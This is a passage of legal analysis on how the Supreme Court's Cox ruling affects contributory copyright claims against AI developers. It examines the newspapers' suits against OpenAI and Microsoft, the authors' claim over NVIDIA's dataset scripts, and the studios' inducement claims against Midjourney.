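The New York Times responded two weeks later in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). It accepted the *Cox* test as the governing standard and withdrew the claim about users. It did not ask to allege that OpenAI had induced its users to infringe, although by then it had obtained the companies' documents and testimony. It wanted to allege inducement only against Microsoft, and only for helping OpenAI. The *Daily News* papers did the same. OpenAI consented on the condition that they dismiss the claim with prejudice, meaning they cannot bring it again, and Daily News (2026) records that they agreed.

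Judge Stein addressed the claims in two orders in August. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes the operative parts of both.

| Contributory claim | Plaintiff | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft helped users infringe | *New York Times*, *Daily News* papers | Dismissed with prejudice |
| OpenAI and Microsoft helped users infringe | Center for Investigative Reporting | Plaintiff dropped it in an amended complaint |
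| OpenAI helped users infringe, older models | Ziff Davis | Dismissed with prejudice |
| OpenAI helped users infringe, nine newer models | Ziff Davis | Dismissed without prejudice |
| Microsoft helped OpenAI infringe | *New York Times*, *Daily News* papers | Judge refused to allow new theories; plaintiffs then dropped it |

Ziff Davis can therefore sue again over users of the newer models, which Stein had set aside in December. It would still have to allege inducement or a tailored service.

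Stein denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the plaintiffs had conceded. He still wrote that material contribution "is not a valid theory of contributory liability", as quoted in a later brief by Microsoft (2026). But no one was arguing otherwise, and his view does not bind other judges.

The concession is still good evidence that a claim based only on knowledge and assistance can no longer succeed. The *Times* had already won on this claim once, yet gave it up without defending it. However, the *Times* had less to lose than a plaintiff whose whole case depended on what users did, because the claim was a fallback and OpenAI's motion did not address the direct infringement claims. Such a plaintiff would have more reason to argue that *Cox* does not cover AI developers.

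### The claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI

In their other contributory claim, the newspapers alleged that OpenAI directly infringed by copying articles to train its models and that Microsoft helped. They had based this claim on material contribution too, but in June they asked to replace that theory with the two that survive *Cox*, alleging that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and supplied it with services tailored to infringement. They argued that they had acted within three months of a change in the law and needed no further evidence from the companies. The public versions of their briefs redact the supporting facts.

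Stein refused on August 6. According to Microsoft, he reasoned that *Cox* had not changed either theory and that the newspapers could have pleaded both from the start. Switching now would require reopening evidence-gathering on Microsoft's intent and on whether its services were tailored to infringement.

This seems a little hard on the newspapers, which had little reason to plead the more demanding theories while Stein was upholding an easier one. But *Cox* only removed a theory of liability, so it gave them no new claim to add. Stein ruled on timing and did not decide whether Microsoft had induced infringement. A copyright owner who sues today can plead inducement in its first complaint.

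The newspapers then dropped this claim as well. A group of authors in the same litigation refused to drop theirs, and on September 4 Microsoft moved for judgment on it. The authors say they have already alleged a tailored service, because their complaint describes the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI as "bespoke" and "tailored". Microsoft answers that it tailored the machine to training, which is not always infringement. The authors themselves say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on public-domain or licensed works, and it could have done so on the same machine. Microsoft has the better argument, since the *Cox* test depends on what else a service can be used for, and a custom-built service can have many lawful uses.

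The authors also allege that Microsoft's engineers would have known from their technical work that OpenAI's data included pirated books. If so, Microsoft knew far more about its customer than Cox knew about a household with a shared connection. Microsoft answers that, under the Supreme Court's holding in Cox, continuing to help a customer after learning of its infringement is not enough for liability.

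### Does it matter that a developer can see more than Cox could?

The main objection to applying *Cox* here is that an AI company sees and controls far more than an internet provider does. Cox's only real remedy was to cut off a whole household, whereas a developer can block one answer and let the customer keep using the service. A developer can also keep records of what users ask and receive, as OpenAI did with 20 million chats.

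Some of the Court's language supports the objection. Justice Thomas wrote that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some will infringe. Suppose a developer sees in its logs that one customer extracts a novel every day, chapter by chapter, and says in the chat that he sells the files. The developer then knows much more than that some members of the public will infringe. Ochoa thinks that the majority rejected a straw man when it ruled out liability for "mere knowledge", and that it never asked whether a provider must end the relationship once it learns that a specific user intends to infringe.

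But the holding does not depend on how much the provider knows. To prove intent, a plaintiff must still show inducement or a tailored service. Sotomayor, who disliked the rule, read it the same way, writing that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of secondary liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity".

The facts of *Cox* also weaken the objection. The Fourth Circuit had upheld the verdict because the jury saw evidence that Cox knew of specific repeat infringements, traced them to specific users and kept serving those users to avoid losing revenue. The Supreme Court reversed anyway and did not say that more detailed knowledge would have been enough.

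The Court treated control in much the same way, holding that knowledge of infringement combined with "insufficient action to stop it" does not establish liability. A developer that could have filtered an answer and didn't is in a similar position, at least on a contributory claim, though control still matters to vicarious liability. The objection is therefore a weak reading of the Court's rule, though it is a reasonable argument for a different one.

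Scholars mostly agree on what the language of *Cox* means, even where they dislike it. Ochoa says that, taken literally, *Cox* protects a provider that knows of specific infringing files unless it takes affirmative steps to promote infringement. Cotropia and Gibson support the result but complain that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". Before *Cox*, a platform such as YouTube was liable if it received notice of a specific infringing video and left it up. Cotropia and Gibson expect platforms to argue now that they lacked intent even after receiving such notice.

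Their comments on search engines may be more useful for AI. They think *Cox* may have put search engines in nearly the same position as internet providers, because knowingly linking to an infringing page does not induce anyone to infringe. A search engine receives every query, chooses what to show and can remove a result. If it is protected anyway, a chatbot developer cannot fall outside the rule just because it can see prompts and filter outputs. A chatbot does differ in producing a copy rather than linking to somebody else's, but that difference bears on whether the developer is a direct infringer.

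Ochoa also notes that the standard the Court rejected in *Cox* is almost identical to the Court's own rule for trademarks. Under *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a company is liable if it keeps supplying a product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. The *Cox* majority did not mention *Inwood*. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule and appeals courts to split over it. Until the courts settle the matter, a developer that keeps serving a customer it knows is producing fake logos could avoid copyright liability but still be liable under trademark law.

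Lower courts may not follow the opinion as literally as these scholars read it. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will ask judges to infer intent from specific knowledge, and notes that one court had already distinguished *Cox* on similar grounds, which he calls tenuous. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's survey of the first three months, covers a suit by the photographer Michael Grecco against Twitter, now X. Grecco alleged that the platform had specific notice of infringement and failed to act, and his claim survived. The judge had to take the allegations as true at that early stage, but OpenAI's motion in New York rested on the argument that such a claim fails at the same stage.

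Google has made the same argument as OpenAI in the same New York court. Textbook publishers accuse Google of running shopping ads for merchants who sold pirated copies. TorrentFreak's *Google Uses Cox Ruling to Kill Last Copyright Claim* reports that Google sought judgment on their contributory claim the month after *Cox*. The knowledge-and-control objection applies much better to Google than to Cox, because Google runs the ads on its own platform and can take them down.

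## When a model or tool counts as tailored to infringement

A copyright owner who can no longer rely on a developer's knowledge of infringement, and has no evidence that the developer encouraged it, can still try to prove that the service is tailored to infringement. To do so, the owner must show that the service is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses.

A general-purpose AI model passes this test easily. Cases are harder when a developer supplies a narrow tool as part of a general product, because the Supreme Court did not say whether the tool or the whole product has to pass. In May 2026, a federal judge in California applied the test to the narrow tool in a suit by book authors against the chipmaker NVIDIA, and let their claim continue.

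### What the words require

The word "capable" means that a court considers what people could do with a product as well as what they do now. Justice Breyer therefore found about 10% lawful use sufficient in his *Grokster* concurrence. He thought the figure might be too low if it would never change, but that lawful use could reasonably be expected to grow.

The Supreme Court borrowed the test from patent law. In *Vita-Mix v. Basic Holding* (2009), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, said that a use is not substantial if it is far-fetched, impractical or merely experimental. By that standard, a program that downloads only pirated films would fail the test even if somebody could use it to check their connection speed.

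The terms "substantial" and "commercially significant" come from the Betamax opinion, where Justice Stevens used both without distinguishing them. A lawful use can be commercially significant without earning money, since people who taped a program at home to watch later earned nothing from it. The use can also involve copyrighted material, which made up most of what they taped.

Neither Justice Stevens nor Justice Thomas set a percentage. Under a fixed threshold, an unchanged product could become unlawful when its customers' habits changed. A threshold would also not account for the number of lawful users, who would all lose the product if a court took it off the market.

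Suppose two image models each produce a million pictures a month. Customers of the first use it to make unauthorized copies of film characters, which account for 95% of its pictures. The other 5% are original posters and greeting cards. This model is probably not tailored to infringement, because it makes 50,000 lawful pictures a month and could make many more. The second model can only reproduce frames from one studio's films, and none of its pictures is lawful, so it is tailored to infringement.

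The first result is probable rather than certain because Justice Ginsburg, whose wording the Court adopted in *Cox*, warned in *Grokster* that even a large number of lawful copies may not be substantial if it is small relative to the total volume of copying. Two Justices joined her opinion, two joined Breyer's, and the other three, including Thomas, joined neither. In *Cox*, Thomas did not address this disagreement. A studio could therefore still argue that 5% is too little, though the word "capable" favors the developer.

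Some law firms describe the test more strictly than the Court did. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn't Stop It* gives the example of an online forum that is not tailored to infringement because it is not "principally devoted" to infringing activity. But a forum that was principally devoted to infringement might also pass if it had a substantial lawful use. Fenwick's example of a service that might fail, a technology whose only purpose is getting newly released films without permission, is closer to the second image model.

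### NVIDIA's framework and its scripts

Besides chips, NVIDIA makes language models and the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that other companies use to train their own models. According to the authors, the toolkit included scripts that automatically downloaded a dataset called The Pile and put its text into a form suitable for training.

The Pile is a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text that included Books3, a set of about 196,640 books. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* traces those books to Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated ebooks. A customer who used the scripts to download The Pile would therefore have copied the books.

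Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued NVIDIA in March 2024 over its own use of pirated books for training. They later added a claim that NVIDIA had helped its customers infringe. They alleged that NVIDIA was worried that The Pile took too long to download, so it wrote and distributed code that could download and extract 30 of the dataset's files in about 70 minutes.

NVIDIA had already asked the court to dismiss the claim when the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. On April 3, nine days after the ruling, each side filed a short brief on what it meant for the case.

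NVIDIA (2026) argued that the framework as a whole was a general-purpose product like Cox's internet access. Customers could use it to prepare lawful datasets, to train models on licensed or public-domain text, or for speech recognition and biomolecular analysis, and the plaintiffs' own complaint described it as a way for customers to "create and build their own AI models". NVIDIA added that if the possibility of misuse were enough for liability, the makers of cloud platforms and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run) would also be at risk.

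NVIDIA also played down the download function, arguing that the framework did not run it by default and that a customer would have to modify the script before it downloaded anything. It said the customer could use the script with any other dataset, including their own, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that any customer had downloaded The Pile with an NVIDIA tool.

In *Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the plaintiffs called this misdirection. They said they were suing over the scripts and had never claimed that NVIDIA designed the whole framework for infringement. They said that nobody could use the scripts without downloading their books, so the scripts had no lawful use. They saw nothing in *Cox* to suggest that a company may supply a piracy tool as long as it packages the tool with other software.

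In an earlier brief, NVIDIA had compared its framework to Microsoft Word, which lets people edit a document even if someone else owns the copyright. The plaintiffs made the good point that a fairer comparison would be a version of Word with a function that automatically downloaded pirated text into the document.

The two sides were mostly arguing about different things. The framework obviously has substantial lawful uses, and scripts that can only fetch pirated books do not. If the authors were right about how the scripts worked, the outcome depended on whether the test applied to the framework or to the scripts.

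The authors' second argument was weaker. Thomas had remarked that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", and the authors argued that NVIDIA did, by speeding up the download. But a faster internet connection makes infringement easier too, and the Court defined a tailored service by its lack of lawful uses. NVIDIA was also careless with the definition, writing that the question is whether a service "is designed for infringement". That would be easier for the authors to prove, because a tool designed for infringement may still have other uses.

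### Judge Tigar's order

On May 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, reports that he agreed with the plaintiffs that he should assess only the scripts. He wrote that the scripts "are alleged to have no other purpose" than making infringement faster. He contrasted them with the video recorder in the Betamax case and the internet service in *Cox*, which had many lawful uses.

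The claim survived under both *Cox* routes. On inducement, Tigar held that the authors only had to allege that NVIDIA developed and distributed the code, not that it advertised it as well. He also found that they had adequately alleged knowledge, because NVIDIA had trained its own models on The Pile before giving customers the means to download it. He dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to amend it.

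TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) says this appears to be the first AI training case to apply the *Cox* standard. Its headline overstates the ruling by omitting "alleged". Tigar had to assume the complaint was true and made no finding about what the scripts do. Frankfurt Kurnit is more careful, noting that the plaintiffs still have to establish that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind and that The Pile contained their books.

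The evidence could change the result even if every later judge looks only at the scripts. If NVIDIA is right that a customer could use the same script with any dataset, the script is closer to an ordinary downloader that happens to come with settings for The Pile, and it might pass the test even when judged alone. The plaintiffs must also prove direct infringement by showing that at least one customer used the script to copy the books.

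Fair use may be an even bigger problem for the plaintiffs. NVIDIA argues that training a model on books is fair use. If a court accepted that argument for the customers' copying, downloading The Pile would be a lawful use of the scripts, just as home taping was a lawful use of the Betamax. The scripts would then pass the test even if they could download nothing else. No court has decided this, and the pirated source of the books makes the argument harder for NVIDIA.

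These questions are unlikely to be settled soon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in March, gave the parties until February 12, 2027, to finish gathering facts. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Judge Tigar set a hearing for August 26, 2027, on whether the authors may sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, and put off scheduling summary judgment.

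Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*, reports that the authors filed a new complaint on November 24, a day after Tigar gave them permission, and that NVIDIA's response was due in December. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) quotes TorrentFreak's account of the new allegations, which are that NVIDIA shared pirated books with Adobe, for a project to extract text from 250 million pages of PDFs, and with the AI companies Cohere and Imbue. The authors believe that their own books were included but do not claim direct knowledge. The tailoring test fits these allegations poorly because it was made for tools and services, and NVIDIA is now accused of sharing the books themselves.

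### Choosing what to test

Tigar's choice does not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court gave them little guidance. In *Cox*, the Court treated internet access as a single service and did not separately consider the connections that Cox kept supplying to accounts it knew were infringing, although a music company might have argued that those connections had little lawful use. Justice Sotomayor thought the majority's rule would also protect a provider that knowingly connects a website full of pirated works. A copyright owner therefore probably cannot establish that a service is tailored to infringement by isolating the service provided to one infringing customer.

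NVIDIA's scripts are different because every user gets the same ones, so a judge can assess what a script is able to do without considering who runs it.

Patent law offers more guidance, and it favors the authors. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), a case about optical disc drives, the Federal Circuit held that a company cannot escape liability for a component that is good only for infringement by building it into a larger product with other, separable features. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the same court tested the date picker in Microsoft Outlook, a small calendar tool, rather than Outlook as a whole.

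These decisions do not control copyright cases, and their reasoning is harder to apply there. A patent describes the invention it covers, which helps a judge identify the component that matters. A copyright owner has no such document and may try to define the component as narrowly as possible. Any general-purpose product looks tailored to infringement if "the component" means the product at the moment someone misuses it.

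Courts could sensibly limit the test to what the developer built and supplied as a distinct function, and then consider everything that function can do. A script that could only download pirated books would count as tailored to infringement, but the Betamax's record button would not, because it recorded sports and religious programs as readily as Disney films. This limit is consistent with both *Cox* and Tigar's order, but no court has adopted it.

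### Chatbots, fine-tuned models and downloaders

For a general chatbot, it will rarely matter whether a court tests the whole model or a single feature, because the model passes and so do most of its features. A button that summarizes web pages, for example, works on free articles and government reports as well as on pirated articles. But a button that only retrieved one newspaper's subscriber-only articles might fail, even if the chatbot as a whole passes.

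A copyright owner might argue that a chatbot's ability to recite a particular novel is itself a component with no lawful use. No court has ruled on that argument, but it looks weak because the developer did not build the ability as a separate function, and the ability depends on the same model that answers other users' questions.

Many companies build products on a general model rented from its developer. Suppose a startup does this to sell a service that only writes out the text of current bestsellers. The startup's service may well be tailored to infringement, but the underlying model is not. A developer that knows what the startup is doing resembles the internet provider in Sotomayor's example, so it is probably not contributorily liable unless it encouraged the startup. This too is an inference from *Cox* that no court has tested in an AI case.

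Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. Fine-tuning gives an existing model extra training on a smaller set of material so that it specializes. A model fine-tuned on one artist's paintings probably doesn't count as tailored to infringement, because it can produce new pictures that borrow only the artist's style. It would be more likely to count if it could only reproduce the paintings.

Copyright can protect a franchise's characters, so a model that draws only those characters has fewer lawful uses. It may still have some, since the studio could license it and some customers might make parodies that qualify as fair use. Whether those uses are substantial would depend on evidence about what the model can do and what people want from it.

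The developer has an easier defense if its fine-tuned model can still draw a bicycle or a birthday cake, as many can. But people often distribute fine-tuning as a small add-on file that works only with a larger model. A studio could cite Tigar's order and ask a judge to test the file alone, as he tested the scripts apart from the framework. The developer could answer that the file does nothing by itself and that people use the two together. No court has decided this question for either artists or franchises.

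The order most directly affects people who supply downloaders and dataset tools. A program that downloads from any address a user types in has obvious lawful uses. A script that can only fetch a dataset containing pirated books is at risk, even if its maker gives it away inside a respectable toolkit. A tool with a menu of twenty datasets, one of them pirated, falls between these. It passes if a judge tests the menu as a whole, but the pirated entry may fail if the judge treats each entry as a separate function. Tigar did not have to decide this, because the authors alleged that the scripts had only one use.

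## When a developer counts as encouraging infringement

A general-purpose model has too many lawful uses to count as tailored to infringement, so a copyright owner can hold its developer contributorily liable only by proving inducement, meaning specific acts that encouraged infringement. The most important AI case on this question is a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney, which sells an image generator. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory claim, and he had not ruled by mid-October.

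Inducement is a way to prove contributory liability, not a separate claim. Eight Mile Style, a publisher of Eminem's songs, sued Meta over music on Meta's platforms. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026), the court relied on *Cox* in dismissing a stand-alone inducement claim. A copyright owner can avoid dismissal on this ground by pleading the same facts as part of a contributory claim.

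### The evidence in Grokster

*Grokster* is still the main example of inducement. Grokster and StreamCast's marketing, lack of filters and way of making money persuaded the Supreme Court that the companies wanted people to infringe.

The marketing was the most damaging. Mondaq's *Grokster The Supreme Court Finally Speaks on Indirect Copyright Infringement* quotes a message in which StreamCast asked where Napster's users had gone "when the lights went off". StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news. Grokster and StreamCast also told users they could find popular copyrighted material, such as Top 40 songs. In the opinion on FindLaw, Justice Souter reasoned that companies pursuing former Napster users were serving "a known source of demand for copyright infringement".

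Neither company had tried to develop a filter. The Ninth Circuit had considered this irrelevant because the companies had no duty to monitor their users, but Souter thought it underscored their intent.

Both companies gave their software away and sold advertising. According to the official summary of the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, the advertising space became more valuable as the number of users grew. Since most of the use was infringing, the companies earned more as infringement increased. Souter accepted that this would not prove unlawful intent by itself. Plenty of lawful businesses also earn more when more people use their products.

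### Why a missing filter is not enough

Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, which Thomas cited in *Cox*, a missing filter cannot by itself prove intent when a product has substantial lawful uses. The film companies had argued that it should, and Mondaq (2005) noted the day after *Grokster* was decided that the Court appeared to reject their argument.

The footnote is there because little would be left of the Betamax defense if the absence of a safeguard were enough to prove intent. Under that rule, Sony would probably have lost the Betamax case.

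The Court did not say how much other evidence a copyright owner needs. A developer with no filter and a few ambiguous advertisements could reasonably argue that the footnote still protects it, but the copyright owner could reasonably respond that the advertisements are the other evidence.

### How the Justices read Grokster in Cox

When Justice Thomas described *Grokster* in *Cox*, he mentioned only part of this evidence. He wrote that the companies "promoted and marketed their software as a tool to infringe copyrights" and that downloading copyrighted works was the "principal object" of their business models, but he did not mention filters or advertising revenue. A developer can cite this omission as a sign that promotion is what counts.

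But Thomas did not overrule any part of *Grokster*, and he gave Cox credit for its warnings and suspensions. If these steps help a provider, a court may reasonably give some weight to their absence, within the limits of footnote 12.

Thomas also did not limit inducement to advertising. Besides *Kalem*, the *Ben-Hur* case, he cited *Henry v. A. B. Dick* (1912), a patent case in which, as he described it, the Court found a seller liable because it made the sale "with the purpose and intent" that the buyer would infringe. This gives some support to Judge Tigar's view in the NVIDIA case that distributing a tool can be inducement even if nobody advertises it.

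Justice Sotomayor read *Grokster* as one example of a broader common-law principle, not as one of only two grounds for liability. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) had taken a similar position in its brief. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) describes her as wanting to keep the material contribution test.

Under Sotomayor's approach, a copyright owner might use evidence about an AI developer's filters and ignored complaints to help show that the developer intentionally assisted a particular infringer. Under the majority's test, that evidence matters only if it helps show that the developer encouraged infringement.

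### What the studios say Midjourney did

Disney and Universal, which lost the Betamax case in 1984, sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued on September 4, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* shows that Judge John Kronstadt combined the cases that November.

In *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal mainly claim that Midjourney itself makes infringing copies. Their contributory claim is a fallback in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers are the infringers. The studios filed the complaint before *Cox* and alleged that Midjourney "knowingly and materially contributes to, encourages, and induces" infringement. After *Cox*, only the allegations of encouragement and inducement can still support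 the contributory claim.

Their best evidence is the Explore page, a public gallery on Midjourney's website that displays pictures the service has made for subscribers. Anyone can search it, even without a subscription. The complaint reproduces the results of 32 searches, including "Iron Man", "Yoda", "Shrek" and "Kung Fu Panda". Each search brought up pictures of the studios' characters. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney uses the page to advertise its ability to reproduce those characters.

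The page also shows the prompt behind each picture, so a visitor can copy the prompt for a picture of Darth Vader and get something similar. Souter had named advertising an infringing use and explaining how to infringe as standard examples of inducement, and the published prompts fit the second fairly well.

Midjourney's best answer is that its gallery displays every picture in the same way. The gallery also shows the prompts for landscapes, logos and original monsters, and somebody who searches for Iron Man has already decided what to look for. Showing that person results is more like running a search engine than like StreamCast's pursuit of Napster users. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney curates the results, but only "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it without firsthand knowledge. The gallery would be much stronger evidence of inducement if employees chose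 pictures of Iron Man to attract subscribers than if software displayed whatever subscribers had made.

The complaint also relies on Midjourney's lack of copyright safeguards. Midjourney blocks some requests for nudity and violence and tells the user that its "AI Moderator" is unsure about the prompt. Disney and Universal say it could also block their characters, either by rejecting prompts or by checking pictures before showing them, as other AI companies do.

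This makes it hard for Midjourney to argue that filtering is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that Midjourney wanted people to infringe. A company might block nudity because it offends customers, and allow cartoon characters because it believes many of the pictures are fair use or because it does not care. *Cox* protects a company that is only indifferent, and under footnote 12 the studios cannot rely on the missing filter alone.

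Disney and Universal also sent letters before they sued. Midjourney replied to Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, but according to the complaint it never gave a fuller answer and never replied to Universal. It released a new version of its model the following April. The letters are good evidence that Midjourney knew what subscribers were making, but evidence of knowledge was not enough to hold Cox liable.

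Finally, Disney and Universal say that Midjourney designed its service to induce infringement because it deliberately trained the model to reproduce their characters. They cite tests by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got pictures of Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa by typing only the word "screencap". The tests suggest that the model readily reproduces characters from its training data. But a user who typed one neutral word was not encouraged to copy Spider-Man. The tests better support the studios' argument that Midjourney itself makes the copies.

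### Midjourney's motion and the studios' reply

In its July motion, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial. *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World) notes that Midjourney was following OpenAI's successful strategy. OpenAI won because the newspapers gave up their claim about users, but the studios suing Midjourney have defended theirs.

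According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that an online service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) says instead that Midjourney argued there is "no evidence" that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The argument MLex describes could succeed, but the one Mealey's describes would be weak at this stage, because the judge must accept the studios' allegations as true, including the allegation that Midjourney displayed their characters.

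In their August opposition, the studios called their complaints "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), and pointed out that the motion did not address their vicarious liability theory. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they also accused Midjourney of misreading *Cox*, which they said does not rule out claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. They are right, since promoting infringement is inducement, but whether they have alleged enough of it is a harder question.

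Midjourney answered on August 25, dismissing the studios' case as a mixture of conclusory allegations, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The point about third parties is fair for some of the evidence. Disney and Universal quote Reddit users who shared pictures of Minions and Deadpool, and a writer on Medium who published prompts for imitating old Disney cartoons. These posts show that some customers like making the characters, but Midjourney wrote none of them.

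This defense is weaker for the Explore page. Subscribers wrote the prompts, but Midjourney built the gallery, published the prompts beside the pictures and allegedly curated the search results. That is probably enough for the claim to continue at a stage when the judge must draw reasonable inferences in the studios' favor. Proving the claim would be harder, because the studios would need evidence of why Midjourney presented the pictures as it did.

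Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by October 17, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), and no later ruling has come to light. Meanwhile, the parties have continued to exchange evidence. On September 29 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data it used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model. The data includes captions, which may show whether Midjourney labeled pictures with the names of the studios' characters. Such labels would give some support to the allegation about design, but they would not show that Midjourney encouraged anyone to use the names.

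### Andersen v. Stability AI

*Andersen v. Stability AI* shows how much less an inducement claim needed before *Cox*. Several artists sued the makers and users of Stable Diffusion, an image model, in San Francisco. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their original complaint in October 2023. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that he found the inducement allegations too conclusory and let the artists try again.

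In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the artists proceed with their revised claim that Stability AI had induced infringement by distributing its model to others. They relied partly on a boast by its then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case*, Orrick thought Mostaque's comments could plausibly show intent to induce infringement, and left the question until the parties had exchanged evidence.

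Runway, another developer the artists sued, argued that it was not responsible for what Stability's chief executive said. Orrick still let the claims against Runway proceed, partly because the artists alleged that typing their names into its products could produce pictures that mimicked their work.

Stability's position after *Cox* is uncertain. Mostaque's public statement about copying is at least a specific act by the company, but he was describing what the model could do, not inviting anyone to use it to reproduce a particular artist's painting. Telling investors that a model is powerful is different from telling customers they can get free copies of paintings. A judge might still let the claim continue if the artists could also show that Stability used the statement to attract users.

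The claim against Runway would now be harder to sustain, because *Cox* requires encouragement, and a product's response to an artist's name shows only what the product can do. The artists would have a better claim if Runway had suggested their names to customers or used imitations of their pictures in its advertising.

Orrick also accepted a theory that Stability had built the model to facilitate infringement. Under *Cox*, that theory is unlikely to succeed if the model has substantial lawful uses, unless building the model counts as encouraging infringement. Tigar's NVIDIA order suggests that it might, but the scripts in that case allegedly had only one use. No known ruling applies *Cox* to the artists' inducement claim.

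### Is writing like an author inducement?

Some copyright owners might argue that a model's basic purpose is inducement, so they don't need to find advertisements that promote infringement. Publishers Weekly made this argument in the week of the *Cox* decision. An internet provider carries whatever its customers send and did not build its network to help them pirate novels, but a language model's developer trains it to produce prose and poetry like that of human authors. When somebody asks for a story in the style of Cormac McCarthy, the model does what its developer built it to do. A publisher might therefore say that if liability depends on intent, the developer's intent is obvious.

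A developer has much more influence over its model's output than Cox had over its subscribers' downloads, because it chooses the training material and works to improve the model's writing. The comparison with an internet provider is therefore only partly fair.

The argument fails because the developer's purpose has to be infringement, and copyright does not protect a writer's style. A new story with long, unpunctuated sentences and a grim desert setting would not infringe unless it also copied protected material. Publishers Weekly's other example, a sonnet that reads like Shakespeare, is weaker still because Shakespeare's works are out of copyright.

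A similar limit came up in *Andersen* under trade dress law, which is separate from copyright and protects a distinctive appearance that buyers associate with a particular maker. The artists also claimed that Midjourney had imitated their trade dress. Orrick let that claim proceed but said that the artists had no protection over broad styles such as "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings".

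The requirement of specific acts is also a problem for the purpose argument. Training a model to write well is an act, but it encourages all kinds of writing. If it were enough for inducement, almost every language model developer would be liable whenever a user infringed, and the protection for products with substantial lawful uses would no longer apply to language models. Thomas rejected liability for Cox even though the case against it was much stronger, since it had notices about particular accounts.

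A narrower version of the argument could succeed. If a developer advertised that subscribers could read new adventures of a particular fictional detective, and the detective's creator had not given permission, the developer would be inviting subscribers to make unauthorized sequels. The publisher could then cite the advertisement as evidence of inducement, without having to argue that good writing is itself unlawful.

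### Conduct that helps or hurts a developer

The table separates conduct that courts have ruled on from conduct whose effect is inferred from those rulings. None of the rulings that a final judgment would rest on involved an AI developer.

| Conduct | Likely effect on an inducement claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising an infringing use | Strong evidence for the claim | Ruling: *Kalem*, *Grokster* |
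| Internal messages showing a wish for infringement | Evidence for the claim | Ruling: *Grokster* |
| Having no filter | Supports other evidence but is not enough alone | Ruling: *Grokster* |
| Warning or suspending infringers | Evidence against the claim | Ruling: *Cox* |
| Showing infringing pictures and their prompts in a gallery | Evidence for the claim, especially if employees chose them | Inference; pending against Midjourney |
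| Suggesting prompts that name protected characters | Strong evidence for the claim | Inference from *Grokster* |
| Adding a copyright filter | Evidence against the claim | Inference from *Cox* |
| Removing a copyright filter | Depends on the reason | Inference |
| Ignoring notices | Should not be enough alone | *Cox*; one trial judge has distinguished it |

Offering suggested prompts is riskier for a developer than offering a gallery because the developer supplies the words. If a user types "superhero" and the website suggests "Spider-Man swinging through New York", the developer has proposed the infringing picture. The developer would have a better defense if software had generated the suggestion from other users' requests and nobody at the company had noticed, but a court might be less forgiving once someone had pointed it out.

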